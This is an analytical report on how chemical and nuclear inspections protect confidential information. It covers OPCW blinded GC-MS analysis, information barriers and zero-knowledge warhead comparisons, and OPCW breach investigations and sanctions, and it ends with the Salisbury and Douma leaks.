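In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency could not confirm that the suspected explosive tests had taken place, and it reported that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened. Later that month, the Board closed its investigation into Iran's past weapons work.

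## Instruments that show inspectors less than they measure

A few millilitres of liquid from a reaction vessel can show whether a chemical plant is making a forbidden chemical. The same liquid also contains the solvent, by-products and traces of the starting materials, from which a chemist can often work out how the company makes its product. Hosts can cover a machine or close a door, but they cannot remove this information from a sample without tampering with the evidence. The OPCW therefore limits what its instruments display, and physicists have spent three decades trying to do something similar for nuclear warheads.

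### Blinded analysis at chemical plants

OPCW inspectors do most of their on-site analysis with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. According to *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014), the chromatograph takes in about a thousandth of a millilitre of the sample and separates its substances, which emerge one after another. The spectrometer then records a pattern that identifies each one. The instrument can easily identify a substance at one part per million, roughly four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel of water, and the analyst does not need to know in advance what to look for.

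Industry had reason to worry about that last feature, because an analyst with the full record can identify much of what is in the sample. Before the CWC entered into force, the commission preparing for the OPCW decided that the equipment must record chemicals relevant to an inspection and suppress everything else. In 1995 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing software to do this. The program, AMDIS, separates each substance's signal, compares it with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals, and displays only the matches. A substance counts as identified if its match score exceeds 80 per cent, according to a 2006 bulletin from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The program can also use the time a substance took to emerge, which helps distinguish chemicals with similar fingerprints.

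The OPCW calls this the "blinded" or "restricted" mode. In "open" mode, analysts can also search commercial libraries of ordinary chemicals. Some governments objected to having those libraries on the instrument's computer at all, so the OPCW took them off the hard disk. Inspectors install them only in open mode and only if the inspected state agrees, according to the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008).

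Blinding limits only what inspectors see on the display. The computer stores the instrument's data before AMDIS screens them, so the host still has to check what leaves the site on the disk, under the same exit rules that cover clothes and filters.

The library determines how much the blinded mode reveals. The OPCW's laboratory and outside laboratories supply the data, independent experts check it, and the Executive Council approves new entries, so member states have the final say over what inspectors may recognise. The OPCW's *Report of the Twelfth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2008) recommended adding riot control agents and the breakdown products of chemical weapons. A larger library lets inspectors recognise more violations, but also lets them learn more about an innocent plant. The board therefore wanted inspectors to use only the entries that suited the purpose of each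 inspection.

### What the blinded mode misses

McGuire and Martin's *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* describes an early American attempt at blinding, an unfinished program from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with a library of about 70 chemicals. The program divided the record into five-minute intervals and showed the analyst only those in which it had found a match. In one test it correctly identified the nerve agent VX in soil. It failed another test, in which British and American scientists had added three related compounds to a liquid and the program found none of them.

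An ordinary analysis had identified all three compounds. They produced small peaks close to a large burst of background signal, which an analyst would normally subtract. In blinded mode, the analyst could not see the background and so could not subtract it. The scientists got matches only after lowering the required score from 0.75 to 0.15, which they noted would not be possible in a real inspection. AMDIS reduces this problem by separating mixed signals automatically, but an analyst in blinded mode still has less chance to notice errors.

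The library may also lack the chemical in the sample. Between September 2006 and March 2008, the OPCW tried out sampling at 13 plants in 13 countries. At one plant, the database lacked data on three of the four treaty-relevant chemicals that the plant had declared, so an instrument in blinded mode could not have identified them. A violator who made a chemical missing from the library would be even harder to catch, since nobody would expect to find that chemical. By 2014 the database covered more than 5,000 listed chemicals, but the convention's lists include whole families of related compounds, so gaps are hard to rule out.

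False alarms were also common. A leaked US cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), gives the OPCW's figures for the first 18 of these inspections. The instrument matched something to the database in 11 of them, and the OPCW reported false positives in ten. Inspectors resolved eight of those ten by looking more closely at the fingerprints and the times at which the substances emerged. For the other two, the host agreed to let them consult a commercial library, which was then possible only in open mode.

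A company with nothing to hide therefore takes a risk by choosing the blinded mode. If the screen shows a match with a chemical weapon precursor, the company's best defence may be to let the inspectors see what the substance is. This probably helps explain why 11 of the first 13 inspections used open mode. The OPCW took the figure as a sign that most governments no longer feared for their companies' secrets. It also reported that those governments had accepted its argument that open mode makes ambiguous results easier to clear up.

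A match can also be correct without indicating a violation. In several inspections, the instrument detected small amounts of listed chemicals that were expected impurities of the plant's normal process. The OPCW's procedures at the time could establish that a chemical was present but not how much. A rough estimate of the amount would have helped inspectors distinguish an impurity from a product, but it would also have revealed more about the process.

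By late 2008 the OPCW was developing a new blinded mode that would allow access to a commercial library if the host agreed, and it hoped to have this ready in 2009. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, an undated poster with data up to 2014, still describes the restricted mode as having no such libraries, and lists that mode among the limitations of chemical analysis.

The United States preferred fewer samples. In the cable, it instructed its diplomats to argue that inspectors should justify each sample by the risks at that particular site and should first consider less intrusive methods. The OPCW replied that under the convention inspectors "shall" take samples at plants that handle direct precursors. It also regards sampling as the most direct check, because nobody can tell what is in a vessel by looking at it and production records alone are not conclusive.

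The burden on industry has been modest. Inspectors usually took one to three samples at a plant. Sampling raised the cost of an inspection by about €15,000 and added two chemists to a team of three. By July 2014 inspectors had completed 68 inspections with sampling. Blinding suits this work because the inspectors know beforehand which chemicals they are looking for. It is unsuitable for investigating an alleged chemical attack, where the analysts may have to identify a substance that is not in the database.

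### Samples that leave the site

If the on-site result is ambiguous, the OPCW can send samples to at least two outside laboratories. Inspectors prepare for this by splitting every sample into eight parts. According to the American bulletin, two parts are for the on-site analysis, one goes to the host government, one is held in joint custody, and four are reserved for outside laboratories. The host government can use its part to challenge a result it considers wrong.

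An outside laboratory has better equipment and more time than the inspectors, so it could learn much more about the company's process. The OPCW's confidentiality policy recognises that an analysis done to check compliance might also reveal unrelated secrets. The OPCW requires the laboratories to sign secrecy agreements, and it must account for each sample and tell the inspected state when the laboratory has destroyed or returned it. Tracking the samples protects the material but does much less to protect the results that remain in the laboratory's data files.

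American law goes further and forbids sending samples from a US facility to a laboratory abroad. In 2006 the OPCW had approved two laboratories in the United States, one run by the Army and the other at Livermore. The law keeps American companies' samples away from foreign chemists, but it means the OPCW has to rely on laboratories that work for the inspected government. The OPCW tests the skill of all its designated laboratories every year, but this doesn't guarantee that they would be independent in a serious dispute.

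Old samples can also become more revealing as methods improve. The techniques in the OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026) include isotope ratio measurements and machine learning. Chemical forensics uses impurities and isotopes to infer how somebody made a chemical and where the ingredients came from. Investigators of a chemical attack need that information, but it would also be useful to a competitor. This is a good reason to destroy industrial samples after the inspection.

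### Residues outside the plant

During the American debate over ratifying the CWC, opponents argued that inspectors could learn secrets without sampling any production equipment. One opponent, Kathleen Bailey of the Livermore laboratory, who testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in April 1997, described tests in which scientists collected soil and water near rocket propellant plants. Their analysis revealed classified details of the propellant's composition and production. The instruments also retained residues after cleaning, so somebody could have analysed those residues again elsewhere.

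These results support the OPCW's rules on cleaning equipment and, if necessary, leaving parts of it behind. They are weaker evidence against inspections themselves. If soil at some distance from a building reveals the formula, a foreign agent may be able to collect that soil without any treaty. The scientists were also trying to learn as much as they could, whereas the blinded mode would have hidden most of the relevant signals from an OPCW analyst. But it would not have removed the residue inside the instrument.

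### Information barriers for warheads

Measuring radiation from a nuclear warhead creates the same difficulty, but the secrets are far more dangerous. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detailed gamma spectrum shows which isotopes are present and can help an expert infer what surrounds them, while neutron measurements help determine the amount of plutonium. Nuclear-weapon states classify much of this information, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries build a bomb, so an international inspector cannot simply look at the readings.

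An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996, explored how the agency could use such equipment on plutonium from dismantled weapons. The participants concentrated on a few attributes, such as whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The equipment classed plutonium as weapon grade if it contained no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239.

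The detectors and their computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and the inspector sees a green or red light for each attribute. If the minimum mass is 2 kilograms, the light is green for both 2.1 and 5 kilograms. The inspector learns that the container holds a significant amount of weapon-grade plutonium, but not how much a particular warhead design uses.

Such a test cannot show that the object is a warhead. A government could keep its warheads and present stockpiled plutonium of the right grade and mass. This mattered little for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to ensure that surplus material never returned to weapons, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty that required states to dismantle a certain number of warheads.

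The initiative ended in 2002 with prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country placed weapon material under the system. Russian scientists continued the technical work and in 2009 demonstrated a device at Sarov that tested for the presence of plutonium, its grade, and whether its mass was at least 2 kilograms.

Britain and Norway began a similar collaboration in 2007, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in verifying disarmament. Together they built an information barrier with a gamma-ray detector and simple electronics that both sides could examine. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians protecting the secrets of an imaginary nuclear-weapon state and British experts inspecting it. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The exercise tested the procedures realistically, but it did not test the equipment on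 a real warhead or against a host determined to cheat.

### One box that both sides must trust

The host has to be sure that the box does not record or transmit the secret spectrum, and may suspect that a box supplied by the inspectors contains a hidden memory chip. The inspectors have to be sure that the box measures what is in front of it. If the host supplied it, they may suspect that it was programmed to show green whenever somebody presses a hidden switch.

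Older treaties dealt with part of this problem when the inspectors' equipment arrived. Greco notes that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, escorts could examine the equipment and impound anything whose technical features went beyond what the inspection required. This protects the host but does not help inspectors who need to examine a box after use, because the host has good reason never to release a box that has been near a warhead.

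The two sides can instead build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose among them at random. Suppose there are ten, and the host has secretly altered one. The inspectors take five home to dismantle and pick one of the remaining five for the measurement. The altered box escapes dismantling half the time, and the inspectors then pick it one time in five, so the host succeeds one time in ten. Altering two boxes lowers the host's chance slightly, to about 9 per cent, because the inspectors are more likely to take an altered one home. These odds assume that the inspectors would recognise an alteration when they dismantled the box, which is difficult in a modern processor with billions of transistors.

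Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to inspect with fairly simple equipment, and it was designed when nobody was likely to tamper with it to deceive weapons inspectors. Both features make hidden functions less likely, but both sides still have to trust a computer that briefly holds the secret.

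### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a measurement in which the inspectors' detectors never show the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have also applied zero-knowledge proofs to claims about AI training.

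The method compares each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the object to an array of detectors on the other side. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a rough image of the design. The host hides that image by secretly preloading each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to the same agreed number.

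Suppose the agreed total for a single detector is 5,000 counts. The host knows that a genuine warhead will add 3,200, so it preloads the detector with 1,800. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their number, so a genuine warhead will bring the total to 5,000, plus or minus about 71 (one standard deviation). A fake that adds only 2,700 will bring it to about 4,500, a shortfall of about seven standard deviations, which chance almost never produces.

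Detecting subtler fakes takes longer measurements. If the host and inspectors agree to collect ten times as many counts, the shortfall grows tenfold, but the random variation grows only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

| Counts the item adds | Total | Standard deviations below 5,000 | With ten times as many counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 (genuine) | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,100 | 4,900 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
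| 3,000 | 4,800 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 2,700 | 4,500 | 7.1 | 22.4 |

A dishonest host might try to make the fake pass by preloading its detector with 2,300 counts instead of 1,800. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. If they swap the two sets, the fake produces 4,500 counts and the genuine warhead 5,500, and both readings expose the fraud. The host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection once, 3 per cent five times in a row, and about 0.1 per cent ten times in a row.

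When the items match, the inspectors see only random numbers scattered around 5,000. They could have generated the same numbers without a warhead, so the readings cannot contain information about its design. This holds only if the preload also varies randomly. If the host preloaded exactly 1,800 counts every time, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, with a standard deviation of 57 instead of 71. After enough repetitions, an inspector could measure the standard deviation, square it and recover the 3,200.

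A mismatch does reveal information: a reading of 4,500 means that the item let through 500 fewer neutrons than a genuine warhead would have at that spot. An inspector who already knew that the fake would add 2,700 could add the missing 500 to get the secret 3,200, and an array of detectors would give a map of such differences. This matters little if the host was cheating. But an honest host who places a genuine warhead slightly crooked could also reveal the position of an edge, so the two sides need to align the objects very carefully.

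The reference warhead remains a weak point, because a fake reference would let identical fakes pass. Inspectors could choose the reference at random from the warheads on deployed missiles, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. They would then have to keep it under seal for as long as they needed it for comparisons.

### Laboratory tests and weapons inspections

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) reported the first physical test in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They compared arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes, using detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. These detectors need no electronics, which removes one place to hide a memory or a switch. The system could detect differences between two arrangements,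 and it could confirm that two were the same without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment used no classified object, so it showed that the physics works but not that a weapons laboratory would approve the method.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted a test more sensitive to isotopes, so that a host could not replace weapon material with a similar but useless metal. In *Experimental Demonstration of an Isotope-Sensitive Warhead Verification Technique Using Nuclear Resonance Fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) directed high-energy photons at mock warheads. The photons then struck a foil containing a secret mixture of the same isotopes. Inspectors see only the combined signal from the foil and compare it with the signal for a reference warhead. The measurements distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes, again without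 using a real weapon.

In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese proposal that combined a zero-knowledge protocol with a neural network. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained the network on simulated neutron data to recognise warheads, and put a perforated polythene wall in front of the detector to scramble information about the warheads' shape. With this method inspectors might not need a reference warhead, but they would have to trust the training data and the network, which is much harder to examine than an old home-computer chip.

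The radiation instruments that inspectors have used under nuclear arms treaties are much simpler. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors counted neutrons outside closed canisters in the Soviet Union to check that each held a permitted missile with one warhead rather than a banned one with three. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as its owner had declared. They counted the warheads on deployed missiles by looking at covered objects, and had no instrument for checking whether each was a real warhead.

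## What happens after an alleged breach

Suppose a government accuses an OPCW inspector of passing process data from a chemical plant on its territory to a competitor abroad. The plant's owner may have been the first to notice, but it needs its government's help to guarantee an investigation. Under Part IX of the OPCW policy, the Director-General must investigate any breach that a member state alleges. If the company complains to the OPCW directly, the Director-General has to investigate only if specific facts make a violation reasonably likely.

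### From the allegation to the report

The government sends its allegation in writing and describes, as far as it can, the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage. It may know very little, perhaps only that the competitor has started using the same unusual sequence of temperatures.

After deciding to investigate, the Director-General must immediately send written notice to the states and employees involved. This notice is fair to an innocent inspector, but it also gives a guilty one time to delete messages. Under these procedures, the Director-General cannot suspend the inspector or block access to files until a preliminary review finds a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to conclude that a violation had occurred.

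Similar temperatures might not be enough for a prima facie case, because the competitor could have worked them out independently or hired one of the company's engineers. An email from the inspector to the competitor would almost certainly be enough. If the review finds no prima facie case, the Director-General can consult the government further or close the investigation and report that finding.

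If there is a case, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but gives it details only if the affected government agrees. The investigators collect documents, interview employees in confidence and consult the company through its government. They can ask other governments that received copies how they handled them. Employees must provide facts related to the investigation and their duties, but the investigators may not use coercion. Part IX gives the investigators no power to search an inspector's home, seize a private phone or make the competitor open its files. They need a national government's help to do any of these things, and that government has to cooperate only "to the extent possible".

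During the investigation, the Director-General can take the inspector off certain duties, withhold pay, deny access to particular information or, in a serious case, suspend the inspector. The inspector must receive a registered letter with the reasons for the decision and how to challenge it.

If the investigation lasts more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone entitled to the full final report, except the people under investigation. The progress report explains what the investigators have done and what is delaying them. If the obstacles look likely to persist, the Director-General can end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW's dispute body, to consider the case.

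The final report comes in two versions. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including the accused inspector and the government that made the allegation. Any member state may request the other version, which leaves out confidential material and private details about staff. The Director-General's yearly report on confidentiality also includes a summary. If the investigators find a breach, they assess in the report whether it was deliberate, which obligations it violated, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether anyone profited. If they find none, they should use the report to clear the accused by name or at least by an explicit statement.

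The Director-General personally directs the investigation, although a senior employee may carry it out, and then decides on the punishment. The investigation might therefore expose poor management by the person directing it. Part IX makes no separate arrangement for cases where the Director-General is a suspect.

### Leaks and broken rules

Under the OPCW policy, a breach of confidentiality includes any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or consequences. A violation of the obligation to protect information occurs when someone ignores the handling rules and creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody sees the information.

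An inspector who leaves a process diagram in an unlocked hotel room has committed a violation. If a cleaner reads it, there has also been a breach, even if the cleaner does not understand it. An inspector who sells the diagram has committed both. The policy acknowledges that violations and breaches overlap considerably. The definitions apply less clearly when hackers steal a file that everyone in the Secretariat handled correctly, because the information has reached an unauthorised person but no employee has disclosed it.

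The distinction matters most when investigators cannot trace a leak. Suppose the access log shows that the inspector copied the diagram without permission, but nobody can prove that the copy reached the competitor. The Director-General can still discipline the inspector for copying it, but the company would have no proof that the OPCW was the source of its loss.

### Sanctions and immunity

What the Director-General can do to a culprit depends on where that person or organisation stands in relation to the OPCW.

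| Culprit | What the Director-General can do | What depends on governments |
|---|---|---|
| Serving employee | Impose discipline under the staff rules; waive immunity in a serious case | Prosecution after a waiver |
| Former employee | Issue a written censure; bar the person from future OPCW jobs; withdraw financial or other entitlements; waive any remaining immunity in a serious case | Prosecution after a waiver |
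| Company or private person | Ask the responsible government for help | Any prosecution or other legal action |
| Member government | Request an explanation; raise the matter with the Executive Council | Any penalty |

Losing entitlements could hurt a former employee with a large balance in the Provident Fund, the OPCW's staff savings scheme. A hiring ban has little effect on someone who has retired or already works for the competitor.

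Secrecy agreements add some protection, and the policy suggests checking whether the inspector's agreement could support legal action. But under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, these agreements last only five years after the employee leaves, and a chemical process may stay valuable for much longer. The employee must still keep the information secret after the agreement expires, but no contract backs that duty.

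The most serious sanction is criminal prosecution, but inspectors have immunity for what they do in their official work. This protects them from governments that might prosecute them because they dislike their findings. The annex allows the Director-General to waive immunity for "serious breaches". The policy also requires that investigators have established individual responsibility and that the breach has caused damage. If the authorities catch the inspector before the competitor can use the diagram, the inspector might therefore keep immunity despite having acted deliberately. An inspector can also challenge the waiver through the OPCW's staff procedures.

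Even after a waiver, a prosecution requires a country that has a law covering the offence, jurisdiction over the inspector and the will to prosecute. The inspector might be a citizen of one country, have copied the file in the Netherlands, sold it in a third country and retired to a fourth. Under the policy, member states should make prosecution possible, but each decides whether its own law applies. If the inspector has moved to a country outside the CWC, the Director-General may ask the Council or the Conference for permission to approach that country's government.

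The experts who drafted the policy knew about this gap. According to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), they discussed what should happen after a waiver, including whether several countries could have jurisdiction at once. They put a general provision in the draft and left the practical questions for further study. They also stressed the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions". The 2017 text still left the application of national law to individual governments.

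### The Confidentiality Commission

If the accusing government is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report and further consultations fail, it can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission. The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them and the Conference appoints them, but they serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from the Secretariat. They may be experts in law, dispute resolution, data security or the chemical industry.

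The commission deals with breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. It can also consider disputes between two states if they choose to use the commission, and other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. Neither a company nor an inspector who believes an accusation is false can bring a case, although the inspector can appeal against any punishment.

The commission tries mediation first. It would normally form a committee of five, with one member from each region, to help the government and the OPCW reach a settlement. If they agree, the full commission certifies the result. If not, it writes a report on the facts and recommends what to do next. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of all its members (14 votes).

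Neither side has to follow the recommendations. Under the OPCW policy, the commission can make a binding decision in a dispute between two states if both consent to arbitration. The policy does not mention binding arbitration between a state and the OPCW itself, which is what the hypothetical government would want. But the commission seems to have expected such cases. At its first meeting in 1997, it proposed that the parties to a dispute pay the costs under existing arbitration rules, including a set for disputes between states and international organisations (OPCW).

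Nobody appears to have tested any of this in a real dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that no one had asked the commission to resolve one in almost two decades. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, spoke of disputes only as something that might arise. The commission's members practise on imaginary cases, and Melono described that year's exercise, in which they would rehearse conciliation and arbitration with help, for the first time, from staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Under a 1998 agreement with the OPCW, the court would act as the commission's registry so that the Secretariat would not be administering a case against itself.

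The commission's latest known report, on its 27th meeting, is dated 31 October 2025. The Conference noted it that November without mentioning a dispute, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The commission must report every year on the number and type of disputes it has handled, but the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists reports only from its first two meetings, in 1997 and 1998. Governments have meanwhile revised its operating procedures three times, most recently in 2022.

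The commission may have had no cases because serious leaks are rare, or because governments settle them quietly or see little point in a long procedure with a non-binding result. Companies may also seldom discover who leaked their secrets. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the OPCW protects information. If a case did arise, the members would have no precedents to follow.

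### What is known of the IAEA's procedure

Under Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must also have procedures for breaches, but very little about them is public. An outsider cannot look up whether the Director-General must investigate every allegation by a state, how long an investigation may take, or who receives the report. The company in the hypothetical case would have to ask its government for these details.

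The IAEA's public rules mainly cover the beginning and end of the process. The agency can discipline serving employees who break the secrecy rules in its staff regulations. The 1959 agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities requires the agency to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The agency judges whether those conditions apply. A prosecution would then depend on a national government, as at the OPCW.

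The IAEA has no equivalent of the Confidentiality Commission, although Iran has called for one. But the model safeguards agreement of 1971 provides for binding arbitration, which may be stronger. If a state and the agency cannot settle a dispute about the agreement by negotiation, either can normally demand arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Because the agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets, a state could in principle ask the arbitrators to decide whether the agency had failed to do so.

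Arbitration would be an awkward way to deal with a single dishonest inspector. The arbitrators would decide whether the agency had met its obligations, and they would have no special power to find out who leaked a file. Arbitration would better suit a dispute over the rules, such as how much detail the agency may give its Board.

### Who pays for a lost secret

Punishing the inspector does not compensate the company. A competitor that has the process data can keep using it, and the inspector's salary and savings may be worth far less than the process.

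Under the OPCW's annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by members of the Secretariat. Member states fund the OPCW, so a large award against it would in effect make governments pay for one employee's crime, and might leave less money for inspections. But the exemption also means that if the OPCW's own carelessness leads to a breach, the inspected company bears the loss, even though it had no choice about admitting the inspectors.

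In 1995, the experts drafting the OPCW's confidentiality policy held a general discussion of compensation for breaches. They noted that nobody had made a further proposal, and asked governments and the Secretariat to keep studying the subject (Preparatory Commission for the OPCW). The policy now leaves compensation to individual states, which may also make separate arrangements with the OPCW.

The IAEA's rules are less definite. Under the model safeguards agreement, a state and the agency use international law to settle claims for damage caused by safeguards, except damage from nuclear accidents. A state might therefore be able to claim on behalf of a company, but the agreement gives the company no right to payment and does not explain how to value a trade secret. Neither organisation runs an insurance scheme for companies.

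Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company that loses proprietary information through an OPCW inspector can sue the US government for taking its property without just compensation. The case goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The company must give the government a year's notice before suing, and during that year officials are to seek redress by diplomatic and other means.

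In the American court, the company first has to make a prima facie case that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its information without authorisation. The burden then shifts to the government to disprove the claim, whereas at the OPCW a prima facie case only lets the investigation continue. The judges consider, among other things, how valuable the information was, how available it was elsewhere, and whether the technology appeared somewhere else within a reasonable time after the inspection.

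This rule helps a company that can show the competitor started using the company's process soon after an inspection but cannot produce the inspector's email. It could also make the government pay for a leak that never happened, because it is very difficult to prove that no inspector disclosed a secret, especially when the relevant records are in The Hague. It may be reasonable for the government to bear that risk, since it requires companies to admit foreign inspectors. It is unclear whether any company has brought such a claim, so it is also unclear how much evidence the judges would demand.

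The act also makes it American policy to recover such payments from the foreigners responsible and provides for sanctions against foreign companies and governments involved. A competitor with business in the United States might fear those sanctions more than anything the OPCW could do. A company in a country without a similar law would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law, which might let it sue the competitor if it could prove where the data came from.

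### What punishment can deter

An inspector thinking about selling a secret has to consider both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose discovery would cost the inspector €500,000 in future salary and benefits. If p is the chance that investigators identify and punish the inspector, the expected loss is

p × €500,000.

| Chance of punishment | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | €250,000 |
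| 10% | €50,000 |
| 2% | €10,000 |

An inspector who cared only about money would refuse a €60,000 bribe if the chance of punishment were 50 per cent, but accept it if the chance were 10 per cent. Most inspectors presumably have other reasons to be honest, and prison would greatly increase the penalty. But the calculation shows why even a severe penalty does little to deter leaks if the OPCW can rarely prove who was responsible.

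Proof is especially difficult when the secret is an idea. Suppose five inspectors and five analysts at the OPCW have seen the process diagram, and 90 of the company's employees also know the process. If each person is equally likely to have leaked it, there is a 10 per cent chance that the source was at the OPCW and a 1 per cent chance that it was any particular inspector. An access log can confirm that the ten OPCW employees opened the file, but not which of them, if any, later described the process to the competitor. A payment from the competitor to one inspector would make that inspector a far more likely source, but finding it would probably require a police investigation.

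By contrast, an employee who breaks a handling rule often leaves evidence in the logs, even if no secret gets out. Punishing these violations as well as breaches lets the OPCW act on misconduct it can often prove, and may stop bad habits before they lead to a leak.

Punishment is least useful when a government is behind the breach. If an inspector was spying for their home country, that country has little reason to prosecute. It may have offered the inspector a job or a pension to replace whatever the OPCW withdraws. A production figure leaked from a declaration could also have come from any of more than 190 governments. If investigators identify the government responsible, the OPCW policy requires it to help resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action, in effect against its own officials.

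The Director-General can ask the Executive Council to respond, but the Council consists of governments with their own alliances and interests. Member states can take stronger measures through the Conference, which in 2021 suspended some of Syria's rights as a member over its possession and use of chemical weapons. A similar response to a leak of another country's process diagram seems very unlikely. The more likely consequence for a government that leaks is that others will trust it less and hide more from inspectors, which also harms states that leaked nothing.

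An employee may also leak for reasons other than money or espionage. Someone who believes that the OPCW is suppressing evidence, as critics of its Douma investigation alleged, may accept censure or the loss of a job to make that evidence public.

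## Leaks from OPCW investigations in Salisbury and Douma

The best-known leaks of confidential OPCW material came from investigations of poisonings and had little to do with industrial secrets. A member government disclosed a laboratory's results from the investigation of an attack in Salisbury. The OPCW blamed leaks from its investigation of an attack in Douma on two former inspectors, who accused it of suppressing evidence.

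### A control sample in Salisbury

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain also asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and four designated laboratories analysed the samples. The OPCW sent its report, dated 12 April, to Britain and, at Britain's request, to every other member state.

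Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. According to RFE/RL, Lavrov cited a laboratory report dated 27 March as evidence that the samples contained BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but seldom kills them. He also said that NATO countries had possessed BZ and that Russia had never developed it.

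The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April that a BZ precursor had been in the control sample, as reported in PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. The OPCW sends a control sample containing a known chemical along with the real samples to test whether the laboratory detects it. Finding the precursor was therefore a sign that the Spiez laboratory was working properly. But anyone who saw the result without knowing which sample it came from could conclude that the attackers had used BZ.

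The laboratory could not correct this itself. Its spokesman told Russian media that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The OPCW had to answer instead, which meant revealing part of its own quality control.

Üzümcü rebuked Russia in front of the Executive Council, but no penalty for Russia is known. It is unclear whether the OPCW ever opened a formal breach investigation or how Moscow got the report, though Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wifi the day before Lavrov spoke, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria*.

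### The engineering assessment

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which was responsible for establishing whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, spent almost a year on the case. In its final report of 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

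Working out who was responsible for the attack depended largely on how two yellow gas cylinders had got to where they were found. One lay on a bed in a room with a hole in the roof, and the other lay on a balcony above a hole into the room below. If they had fallen from an aircraft, the Syrian government was the obvious suspect, because the rebels had no air force. If somebody had carried them there, the rebels might have staged the attack.

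On or about 13 May 2019, a group of British academics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published a 15-page engineering assessment of the cylinders on its website. The author was Ian Henderson, whom Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) describes as a South African engineer and veteran OPCW official. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. The Working Group went well beyond this judgment of probability and declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attack was staged.

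The OPCW had told Henderson that his document related to who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he should give it to a new team set up to identify attackers (Al-Bab). This explanation is only partly convincing, because the mission had itself consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy about the cylinders.

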